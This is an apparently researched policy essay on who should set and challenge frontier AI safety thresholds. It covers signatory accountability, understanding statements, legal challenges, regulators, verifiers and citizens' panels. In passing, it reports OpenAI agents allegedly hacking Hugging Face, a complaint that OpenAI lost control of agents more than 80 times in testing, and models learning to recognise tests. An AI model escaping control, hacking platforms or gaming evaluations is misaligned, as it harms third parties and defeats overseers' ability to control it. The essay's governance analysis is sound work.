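There is some evidence that naming people changes what they do, but none of it is strong, and most comes from asking those involved. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the Senior Managers Regime, evaluated it in December 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on behaviour, and the regulator concluded that senior people were taking more responsibility for their actions. However, the firms were judging their own supervisor's policy, so they may have praised it more than they would have otherwise. The other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reported in 2019 that senior managers understood what they were accountable for, but it was less convinced that banks had tailored their conduct training to people's jobs.

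Neither review could establish which loans or products a bank would have approved without the regime. In July 2025, the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes intended to cut the cost of administering the regime while keeping the principle of individual accountability. This suggests that the government still thinks the principle works, which is some evidence that it does, though not a measurement of its effect.

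Ministerial directions are better documented. Institute for Government (2021) says that ministers who hear that a policy may be poor value or unworkable normally pursue other options. Directions averaged fewer than three a year for most of the decade before 2020. The government's collection of *Ministerial Directions* has none from 2011 to 2014, the first years in which the government presumed that directions would be published. Perhaps ministers didn't want their names on a public document that recorded an official's objection, but they may equally have had few disputes with their officials, or have changed their plans because the advice was good.

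In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, ministers issued 19 directions, more than in any earlier year. If publication deters ministers, it doesn't deter them when they think the need is urgent. This seems about right for AI as well. A developer might have a good reason to release a model over its advisers' objections, for example to help defenders fix security flaws that attackers had already found. A rule requiring a signature would allow this, but would probably discourage the developer from overriding its advisers routinely.

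### Blame and caution

Naming one person can make them a scapegoat. A company might require its head of safety to sign every release, without the power to refuse, and then dismiss them after an accident. Even a signatory with the power to refuse could be blamed far more than their mistake warrants. Thompson points out that the harm from a large failure can exceed what the individuals involved could reasonably answer for, even taking all their faults together.

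The British system for spending deals with this better than the banking one, because it protects the official who objects. Prospect's *No minister* describes a direction, given in a letter from the minister, as a form of protection for civil servants. The FDA's rule is similar in that an official who loses an appeal needn't sign the result. Both systems put the decision in the name of the person who had the power to make it, and an AI company would have to do the same. It would also help to judge signatories by what they could have known when they signed, as bankers are judged under the duty to take reasonable steps.

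A signatory might also become too cautious, because people will remember a dangerous model the signatory released but forget a useful one that was delayed. Under the formula for treating a model as dangerous, the cut-off is a 5% probability of danger if a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If fear for their career makes the signatory weigh missed dangers twice as heavily, the cut-off falls to about 2.6%. They would then hold back a model with a 4% probability of danger, which their company's standard would allow them to release.

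This is a drawback, but personal accountability doesn't always make signatories stricter. Woodcock put her name to an approval, but whoever refused would also have been named, in front of the families who had come to the hearing. In a frontier AI company, the executives who sign usually own shares and can see what their competitors are about to release. Some personal risk might only offset the pressure to go ahead. If signatories did turn out to be stricter than the standard, the company could at least see this in their written reasons and correct it.

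### Signing without understanding

The signatory may not understand what they are signing. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that this is becoming more common in AI. Companies are in a hurry, and AI systems can now write safety documents that look coherent even if no human has thought them through. A well-argued document used to be fairly good evidence that whoever wrote it understood the system, but it no longer is.

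Their proposal is that the decision-maker write a Personal Understanding Statement, which claims that they understand enough to make a specified decision and gives evidence for that claim. It covers four things:

- the system and the setting in which people will use it;
- the argument that it is safe;
- the decision itself, including what follows if it is wrong;
- the reason for asking this question instead of another one.

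For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. To test this, somebody might ask an executive to retell the safety argument in their own words, defend it without help from an AI, or find the flaw in a plausible argument written by an AI.

Nobody expects a chief executive to follow every detail. The statement marks which parts of the case the signatory grasps directly and which they take from others, and they must explain why their trust in others is justified. A register lists what they don't grasp and whether the decision depends on it. An executive approving Astra could reasonably leave the virology to virologists, but would need to know themselves how OpenAI had scored refusals, because one of the test verdicts depended on it.

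Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose chief executive wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people. RobotCorp tolerates up to $10 million in damage from faulty code. They found that the safety argument Google DeepMind had published for the model covered only Google's internal use and only "severe" harm, which they took to mean more than $1 billion. A chief executive who signed off based on that document would have unknowingly adopted a limit 100 times as high as the company's own.

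The exercise also changed the decision. The team concluded that it couldn't justify deploying the agent as first proposed, and turned to the more modest question of whether to invest in better controls and evidence. Some members found that they still didn't understand parts of a case they had helped to build. But the company was fictional, and nobody took the tests of understanding that the team devised. We don't yet know whether real executives would agree to take such tests, or whether passing them would lead to better decisions.

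Long chains of trust are a further difficulty, which Barrett and colleagues leave open. A chief executive may rely on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. British banking regulators have already dealt with a short chain of this kind. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, formerly the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that the bank got adequate assurance that its main contractor was ready. The regulator expected him to have better grounds for relying on the contractor's work, not to have checked it himself.

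The last item in the statement, the reason for asking this question instead of another, matters most for the choice of standard. A signatory could understand every test result and still approve a model because they asked the wrong question. An executive can often sign in good conscience if the question is whether a model is riskier than a competitor's, but might not be able to if the question is whether the risk is acceptable at all. The statement would require the executive to explain why they had asked the easier question.

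## Letting outsiders challenge the standard

The executive's explanation is worth little if nobody outside the company can object to it. Suppose a virologist reads that OpenAI's threshold for its virology test is 31% and thinks it should be 20%. The virologist can write to OpenAI or publish an article, but OpenAI doesn't have to answer. How much power an outsider has over such a decision depends on five questions:

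- Who may challenge it?
- On what grounds?
- With what information?
- Before whom?
- With what possible result?

A generous answer to one question can't make up for a poor answer to another.

It matters which grounds for challenge are allowed. A challenger might argue that a developer broke its own rule, that it had bad reasons for the rule, or that it was trying to prevent the wrong harms. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares a 2022 White House blueprint, which included discrimination among safety problems, with a Californian bill that dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. A panel that heard only complaints about faulty virology tests would not consider a complaint that a model discriminates.

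The rights to comment, to get a reasoned answer, and to have a decision changed are easy to confuse, but only the last makes a decision contestable in the sense used here. With only a right to comment, the virologist may never learn whether anybody read the letter. A right to a reasoned answer would oblige OpenAI to explain why it prefers 31%, and the virologist could then dispute the explanation. With a right to have the decision changed, the virologist could take a bad explanation to somebody with the power to overturn the threshold or send it back.

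### Pettit's editors

Even if experts should choose the thresholds, as a developer might argue, the philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to let the public challenge them. In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000) and other works, he starts from the idea that people are unfree if somebody else can interfere in their lives at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness depends on the master's mood. A government also has great power to interfere, so citizens need some way to force it to act in their common interest.

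Elections encourage politicians to look for policies that people want, but a government can win an election and then pass off a policy that benefits its friends as one that benefits everyone. Citizens therefore need to be able to challenge particular decisions too. Pettit compares voters to indirect authors of the law and challengers to its editors, who can object to the text but don't write it. Pettit (2004), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, calls this combination a two-dimensional ideal. Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, defines democracy by the goal of empowering ordinary people, not by any particular method. On that view, a court or an expert panel can be democratic if ordinary people can use it.

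In Pettit's account, objectors are entitled to reasons and an impartial hearing, but they may lose. He doesn't give each of them a veto, which would let one person block a policy that everyone else needs.

This account is mainly about governments, but Pettit's idea of freedom also applies to private power, such as that of an employer who can dismiss people on a whim. A developer that decides alone how much epidemic risk is acceptable has power over people who have never used its products. Drivers also impose risks on strangers, but they have to obey speed limits that somebody else set, while this developer sets its own limit.

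A more serious limitation is that outsiders need a decision to challenge, and there may be none if no developer tests for a particular danger. American administrative law has a partial remedy, because a court can fault an agency for failing to consider an option.

### Airbags and arbitrary decisions

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires an American federal agency to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it, and explain the final version. Courts expect the agency to answer significant comments. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious".

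The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. In 1977, the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to start fitting either airbags or automatic seat belts, and it expected airbags in about 60% of new cars. By 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts. The department's road safety agency concluded that the rule would no longer do much good and cancelled it. State Farm, an insurer, was among those who sued.

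All nine justices agreed that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because it hadn't considered simply requiring airbags. Five of them also thought it had dismissed the automatic belts too quickly. The Court sent the matter back and left the agency to decide how safe cars should be, but the agency had to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts supported its choice. In 1984 the department issued a new rule that phased in airbags or automatic belts unless enough states passed seat-belt laws.

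This kind of review suits a disputed safety threshold quite well, because judges don't need to know the right number. If a federal agency had set the 31% threshold, a court could ask why it chose the 80th percentile of experts and whether it considered the 50th. But such review is better at exposing missing reasons than at settling a conflict of values. Four justices wrote in *State Farm* that a newly elected administration may reasonably reassess a rule's costs and benefits. An agency that openly gave more weight to costs, as far as its statute allowed, might well have won.

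Anyone who sues under the Act in federal court also has to show a concrete injury of their own, which is difficult if their complaint is a slightly higher chance of an epidemic. And the Act applies only to federal agencies, so nobody can use it against OpenAI.

### Standards written by private bodies

The EU has more experience with safety rules that private organisations write. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two such organisations, to draft "harmonised standards" that fill in the details of a law. Companies don't have to follow these standards. But once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice determine much of what outsiders can do about these standards.

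In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), a builder sued the supplier of crushed rock used in a Dublin youth centre. The rock contained pyrite, the floors and ceilings cracked, and repairs cost more than €1.5 million. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such rock. In 2016 the Court held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal is part of EU law. It also held that the standard did not bind Irish judges in deciding a contract dispute. It left open whether somebody could have a standard struck down for allowing too much danger.

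*Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) was about access to the standards, which people normally had to buy. Two nonprofits asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In 2024 the Court annulled the refusal, holding that the public has an overriding interest in seeing standards that form part of EU law. It didn't decide whether such standards can have copyright protection. The judgment doesn't give anyone a right to comment on a draft or to have the content changed.

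The first standard written for the AI Act came out in the summer of 2026. It sets requirements for quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The full set of standards was originally due in April 2025, according to a presentation by the Council of the EU, and the deadline later moved to August 2026. The draft standard on risk management went out for comment only in May 2026, and Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 AI standards still under development. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a finished standard has no special legal effect until the Commission has reviewed it and published its reference.

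Any stakeholder in a member country of CEN and CENELEC can comment on a draft standard without belonging to a national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). But in 2025 the two bodies adopted an emergency rule to speed up late standards. If a draft wins enough support at the comment stage, they can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Someone could therefore point out a serious mistake in a draft and still see it published.

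Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained in July 2025 that the Commission wasn't doing enough to keep this process open and accountable. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, decided the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that there was no maladministration, but suggested ways to make the process more transparent. The group got a reasoned answer after 16 months but no binding change.

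Even an ideal procedure for commenting might not affect the choices that matter most. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard on accuracy to describe how companies should choose and document their measures, but to let each company decide how much error is acceptable. And frontier models come under the Code of Practice rather than these standards, which cover high-risk systems such as the melanoma checker.

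### Who can challenge a developer's threshold

The five questions have much weaker answers when a safety claim rests on the developer's own threshold.

| Question | American federal rule | EU harmonised standard | Developer's own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Anyone can comment, and people the rule harms can sue | Stakeholders in member countries can comment | Anyone can criticise, but few have a legal right to challenge |
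| On what grounds? | The rule is unlawful or arbitrary | Any objection to the draft | Mostly broken promises, misleading statements or injury |
| With what information? | The agency's public record | The draft, and later the finished standard | Whatever the developer publishes or a court can obtain |
| Before whom? | The agency, then a court | The standards bodies | The developer, and sometimes a regulator or court |
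| With what result? | A court can set the rule aside | The bodies can revise the standard, perhaps only in its next version | Usually none, unless a regulator or court steps in |

An affected person mostly has to wait until something goes wrong before challenging the standard. In June 2026 a private individual sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco for defective design, failure to warn and negligence (Tech Justice Law, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026). Under one Californian test for defective products, once a plaintiff shows that a design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. If the court applied that test to an AI model, the developer would have to defend its standard in public, though only for the harm this plaintiff suffered.

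In the United States, a developer's competitor can sue over false advertising that loses it business. The competitor would have to point to a misleading statement of fact, such as an invented test score, and a court might treat "safe enough" as an opinion. In the EU, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can send the Commission a reasoned complaint that the model's developer has broken the AI Act. The Commission can then investigate, but the complaint doesn't give the companies a right to a different threshold.

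External evaluators can publish their criticisms if their agreements with the developer allow it, and they can also take them to politicians. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing. These groups know how the companies work and were criticizing the standard of care itself, but the companies have no duty to answer them.

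Regulators can do the most, because they can demand documents as well as criticise. State attorneys general in America, as well as the AI Office, have begun to demand them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face. A coalition of 15 states also demanded information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

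### Complaints and lawsuits so far

The Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework seemed to require extra protections against misbehaviour by a model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the protections were needed only if the model could also work alone for long periods. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company had clarified this in the safety report it published with the model.

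OpenAI interpreted an unclear rule in the same document where it applied the rule, though it may have meant the rule that way all along. It also relied on substitute tests because it had no definitive way to measure how long the model could work alone. An outsider needed somebody independent to settle what the rule required. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny that it was investigating.

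The second accusation came in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project pointed out that this framework doesn't cover loss of control.

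Both accusations are about whether OpenAI kept its promises, and neither could have forced it to make stricter ones. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said of the law.

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT, with claims including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state was seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI and Altman of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

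California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its internal policies, and developed advanced models without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public". It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California still has to prove its case.

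The allegation of inadequate safeguards comes closest to challenging the standard itself, because OpenAI could lose on this point even if it followed every internal policy. The lawsuit relies partly on public nuisance law. To decide whether a nuisance is unreasonable, Californian courts weigh the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct. A judge might therefore have to decide how much danger to outsiders OpenAI's experiments could justify. However, a ruling on how to contain a model during experiments wouldn't necessarily establish when a finished model is safe enough to release.

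The lawsuit also shows how much a challenge depends on access to information. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state can't get the records it wants with subpoenas, the virologist is unlikely to get them with a letter.

### Delay, secrecy and money

The most practical objection to outside challenges is that they are slow. The Supreme Court decided *State Farm* about 20 months after the agency cancelled its rule, and the request for the toy standards took more than five years to succeed. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a model could easily be out of use before a court finished a two-year case about it.

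But a standard usually stays in use longer than any one model. OpenAI has counted refusals as correct answers in several system cards, and a ruling on that practice would still be useful for the next card. Reviewers can also work to a deadline while the product stays on sale. American law already takes a similar approach to petitions asking the Food and Drug Administration to delay approval of a generic medicine. The agency must decide within 150 days, and it can't delay the approval in the meantime unless public health requires it. A panel on frontier AI would need to be faster, perhaps deciding urgent complaints within 30 days.

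Review after release works only if the developer can still act on the result. A developer can restrict a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back one that people have already downloaded, and a later ruling can't undo a harm such as an epidemic. The case for hearing challenges before release is much stronger when the release can't be reversed, even if that causes some delay.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because the best evidence that a threshold is too high might be a working recipe for a weapon. British courts partly solve this problem for secret intelligence by letting a "special advocate" with security clearance see the evidence and argue on behalf of the person it concerns. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that person after seeing it, which is a serious handicap when only that person knows where they were on a certain day. The restriction matters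 less in a dispute about a threshold, because a virologist with clearance can judge the recipe without the challenger's help and report publicly whether it supports the developer's threshold.

Companies also want to keep some information secret simply because it is valuable. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This is another reason not to let companies alone decide what stays secret. Public pressure can also change what stays secret. De Boer and colleagues trace the EU's 2019 reform of food law partly to protests over the secrecy of the safety assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate.

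Rich companies might still make the most use of any right to challenge. Makers of brand-name drugs have filed most of the petitions about generic medicines, and the agency has rejected the great majority. AI companies could likewise file complaints to slow down a competitor. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called for a stricter version. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might help the company keep its lead by creating an obstacle for others.

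A self-interested challenger can still be right. State Farm wanted fewer injury claims to pay, and that interest happened to align with the safety of people in cars. If complaints didn't automatically suspend a release, challengers would also have much less to gain from filing bad ones.

Challengers with a good argument but no money are harder to help. Small nonprofits brought the *Public.Resource.Org* case, the complaint to the Ombudsman and the accusations under SB 53, but those challenges depended mostly on documents and procedure. To show that 31% is the wrong threshold, a challenger might need virologists, a laboratory and access to the model. A panel with its own testing budget could ask the challenger only for a credible reason to doubt the threshold, then commission the experiment itself.

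## Which bodies could hold the decision

Experiments can show how much a model helps a novice to grow a virus, but they can't determine how much help is too much, so somebody has to choose that limit. The developer currently chooses it, and could continue to do so while justifying its choice to a regulator. The other candidates are the regulator itself, a legislature, a standards body, government-licensed private verifiers, and a panel of citizens.

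### Practice in four older industries

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It found that government agencies in these older industries commonly define the acceptable level of risk, after weighing a technology's advantages against the harm it could do. Companies then have to show that their products are safe enough, and government or independent inspectors keep checking them. AI companies, by contrast, mostly govern themselves.

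The agencies don't all choose the same level. Behrens and Özcan put the American limit for severe damage to a reactor's core at one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the French one at one in 100,000. The British regulator relies less on numbers and more on the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. (The study presents the American figures as requirements, which probably makes the system sound stricter than it is, since the NRC decided in 1990 not to use its numerical safety objectives for licensing.)

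Within one country, however, every operator faces the same rules, which would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose four developers each accept a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in 100,000, and a fifth accepts one in 1,000. The fifth accounts for about 96% of the total risk, so the other four developers' caution does little to protect the public.

The study is good evidence that public agencies can do this job while an industry keeps operating. It is weaker evidence that they do it better than anyone else would, because Behrens and Özcan picked four industries with well-developed risk assessment systems and did not compare them with unregulated ones. They also point out that many industries got their safety rules only after a disaster. The United States passed its law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed.

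### A survey of experts

Specialists in AI policy also dislike leaving the choice to companies. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and its partners, reports a survey from autumn 2024 in which 166 of the 379 experts invited took part. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The respondents who described their work were spread fairly evenly across universities, government, business and civil society. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

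| Who should set the thresholds? | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| A panel of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement in the last row got the lowest rating in the survey. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set got the second-highest, 1.54. The experts also worried that companies would play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44).

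The enthusiasm for panels is harder to interpret. The panel in the question included governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people, so almost anybody could support it without saying who should prevail when the members disagreed. The respondents also belong to a network that advises on AI policy, which makes them rather likely to end up on such a panel. They rated input from academics (1.43) well above input from the public (0.66), and some doubted that the public knew enough to contribute.

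### The developer or a regulator

The best argument for letting developers decide is that they know their models. A developer can change a test within days of discovering that its model has learned to recognise it, while a regulator might need months to amend a rule. This is roughly why Martino Lena would let developers keep making the value choices, as long as they had to justify each one to the AI Office.

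But the developer also earns money from the release, and a regulator that only asks for reasons will have to accept a wide range of them. The AI Office could question two companies for months and still find that one tolerates a 1% probability of danger and the other 20%, each with a defensible view of how bad a missed danger is.

A regulator could choose a single standard and has nothing to sell, which supports Koessler and colleagues' preference for regulators. The usual doubt is whether a regulator can keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), analysing one proposed framework for governing frontier AI, warned that a requirement to clear models before release would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. It also noted that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, the government might work faster and more independently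 than a new private industry.

Putting a government in charge of the standard doesn't guarantee that the standard will be explicit. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the system the administration was operating by autumn 2026 as de facto licensing. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework behind the system, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered. By contrast, a virologist who disagrees with OpenAI's 31% figure can at least dispute a specific number.

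### Congress and its three bills

A legislature has the best claim to choose on behalf of everyone, because voters can replace it and both regulators and companies have to obey its laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of the US Congress had for regulating frontier AI in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, but they differ in who would choose the standard.

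| Bill | Who would test models | Who would choose the standard | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, so largely developers and verifiers | The government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | In effect, whoever grants approval | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government | The Commerce Secretary |

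Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, then a discussion draft, argued against self-regulation. "No industry gets to police itself", said Sara Jacobs in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, put more weight on clear rules and an outside check on the companies' work.

A legislature can write much of the standard itself. The 22 July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), an earlier version of the bill, defined mitigation of catastrophic risk as acceptable if it was enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model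 would pass. It would fail under a fixed limit of one in 10,000 a year, because its risk is 100 times that limit.

Under the July definition, a more useful model may lawfully be more dangerous, so a developer can take more risk by exaggerating the benefits. The definition also adds up benefits and losses regardless of whether they fall on the same people. It may be a good rule for a hospital deciding whether to buy a scanner, but people who never use the model might reasonably want a limit on risk that doesn't rise with the model's profits.

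The same text set a baseline by excluding risks from information only if people could already find that information in a similar form somewhere other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer would therefore have found it harder to excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a competitor's chatbot.

Others would still decide most of the details. Developers would identify their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, verifiers would propose the benchmarks and metrics, and an Under Secretary of Commerce would decide whether a verifier's plan was adequate. After a disaster, each could blame another's choice.

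Legislatures are also slow. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, while OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra about two months apart. Companies also help write the laws that govern them. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a leaked draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to prevent. This is a commentator's judgement of a draft, but if Congress enacted a developer's text unchanged, the developer would in effect have set the standard.

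### Standards bodies

Standards bodies can specify details that no legislature would attempt, such as how many times to repeat a test. They also work across borders, and the experts in the Oxford survey wanted internationally harmonised thresholds (1.14).

Standards bodies are less suited to choosing how much risk people should bear than to deciding how to document it. Their committees work by consensus, and people from rival companies will agree more easily on how to document an error rate than on how high it may be. Companies can also afford to send people to meetings for several years, while most affected people can't afford to attend. The European standards for AI have arrived late even though they mostly avoid the hardest question, which is how much risk is acceptable.

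### Licensed private verifiers

Private verifiers could hire specialists at salaries that governments rarely pay, and several of them could try different methods. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published the best-developed proposal in January 2026. Under it, auditors would verify developers' safety claims and assess systems and practices against relevant standards. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A higher level gives outsiders more reason to believe that a developer meets a standard, but someone still has to set that standard.

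Auditors may try to please whoever pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. These changes would be worth copying for AI. But the government had already set the pollution limit, so the experiment is evidence about honest measurement, not about letting auditors choose what to allow.

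The July text of the FRONTIER Act dealt with part of the problem. It barred financial ties between a developer and the auditor who checks whether the developer complies with its own framework, although the developer would still hire that auditor. The separate, licensed verifiers would have to show their independence from the industry. They would lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. That exception would give verifiers good reason to put their doubts in writing.

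However, the threat of losing a licence is weak if only a catastrophe would reveal that a verifier was too lenient. If a verifier's approvals carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. The government would therefore have to recheck a sample of the verifier's work, as in Gujarat.

Private checking is spreading anyway. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. California lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Existing California law lets each developer write its own framework. Unless the bill changes that, auditors could report that a company had broken its own limits but would have no official limits to check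 it against.

### Citizens' panels

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that a risk threshold reflects how much danger a society is willing to bear, so society should set it through democratic deliberation. They say AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over life-or-death decisions and justified lower standards by invoking an arms race and speculative existential risks. They focus mainly on military uses of AI, which they contrast with nuclear and defence systems, whose thresholds society has come to accept.

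The argument about who should decide doesn't depend on their view of existential risk. Somebody who thinks AI could kill everyone has at least as much reason to want the public to choose the limit as somebody who doesn't. Their historical comparison is a little generous to American regulators, who approved reactors for decades without stating an acceptable risk. Democratic deliberation could happen in a parliament as well as in a citizens' panel, but members of parliament have many other things to do, while a panel of a few hundred randomly chosen people could spend several weekends on this one question.

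Companies have tried asking the public what rules AI should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the results into a set of principles, which overlapped by roughly half with its own, and trained a model on them. The public's input measurably changed the model's behaviour. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

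The participants voted on short statements online and didn't discuss them with each other. A trial by Meta and Stanford University the same year came closer to deliberation. Its 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts about how chatbots should behave. In both trials a company helped choose the subject and was free to ignore the answers, and neither group was asked what chance of a catastrophe would be acceptable.

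Simply inviting comments works much less well. Schuett and colleagues also ran a consultation on thresholds that was open to anyone for about two months. It attracted 45 participants, at least three of whom had also answered the expert survey.

A panel would probably struggle to choose between a risk of one in 100,000 and one in a million, as would most people, including experts. It could more easily say how many months of delay to a useful medicine it would accept to avoid a given chance of an epidemic. Whoever wrote the briefing material would heavily influence the answer, so opponents in the debate should write it together.

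A better reason for such a panel to advise rather than decide is that it disbands afterwards. If the limit turns out to be disastrous, no forum can summon 200 former jurors to explain themselves, and it would be unfair to try. But a forum could summon a regulator that had to publish the panel's advice and answer it in writing.

### Five experts, three to two

A hard case shows how these bodies differ. Take the model that completes 55 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 25 and refuses 20, where a score of 70% counts as dangerous. Three of the five experts who review it would count refusals as successes, for a score of 75%, and the other two would count them as failures, for a score of 55%. The developer has no version of the model that doesn't refuse, so nobody can quickly find out how it would have done on the 20 tasks it refused.

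| Body | Who settles the split | What the record contains | Who signs | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under the EU's Code | The company's leadership | The scoring rule and the reasons for release, but not necessarily the split | Whoever the company chooses | No outsider, though the AI Office can question the decision |
| Regulator | An official | The split, if the regulator has a rule like the FDA's | The official | The developer, and sometimes others, in court |
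| Legislature | Nobody, unless the law covers unclear results | The law and the debates about it | No single person | Voters, and sometimes the courts |
| Standards body | A committee, quite possibly by allowing both rules | The published standard | No single person | People who comment on the next version |
| Licensed verifier | The verifier | Its report | The verifier | Whoever the licensing rules allow |
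| Citizens' panel | A majority of its members | The vote and the reasons | No single person | Nobody, unless another body has to adopt the result |

A simple majority among the experts would be a poor way to settle it, because whoever appointed them would have more influence than any one of them. If one of the three fell ill and a colleague with the opposing view took over, the model's rating would change from dangerous to safe without any change in the evidence.

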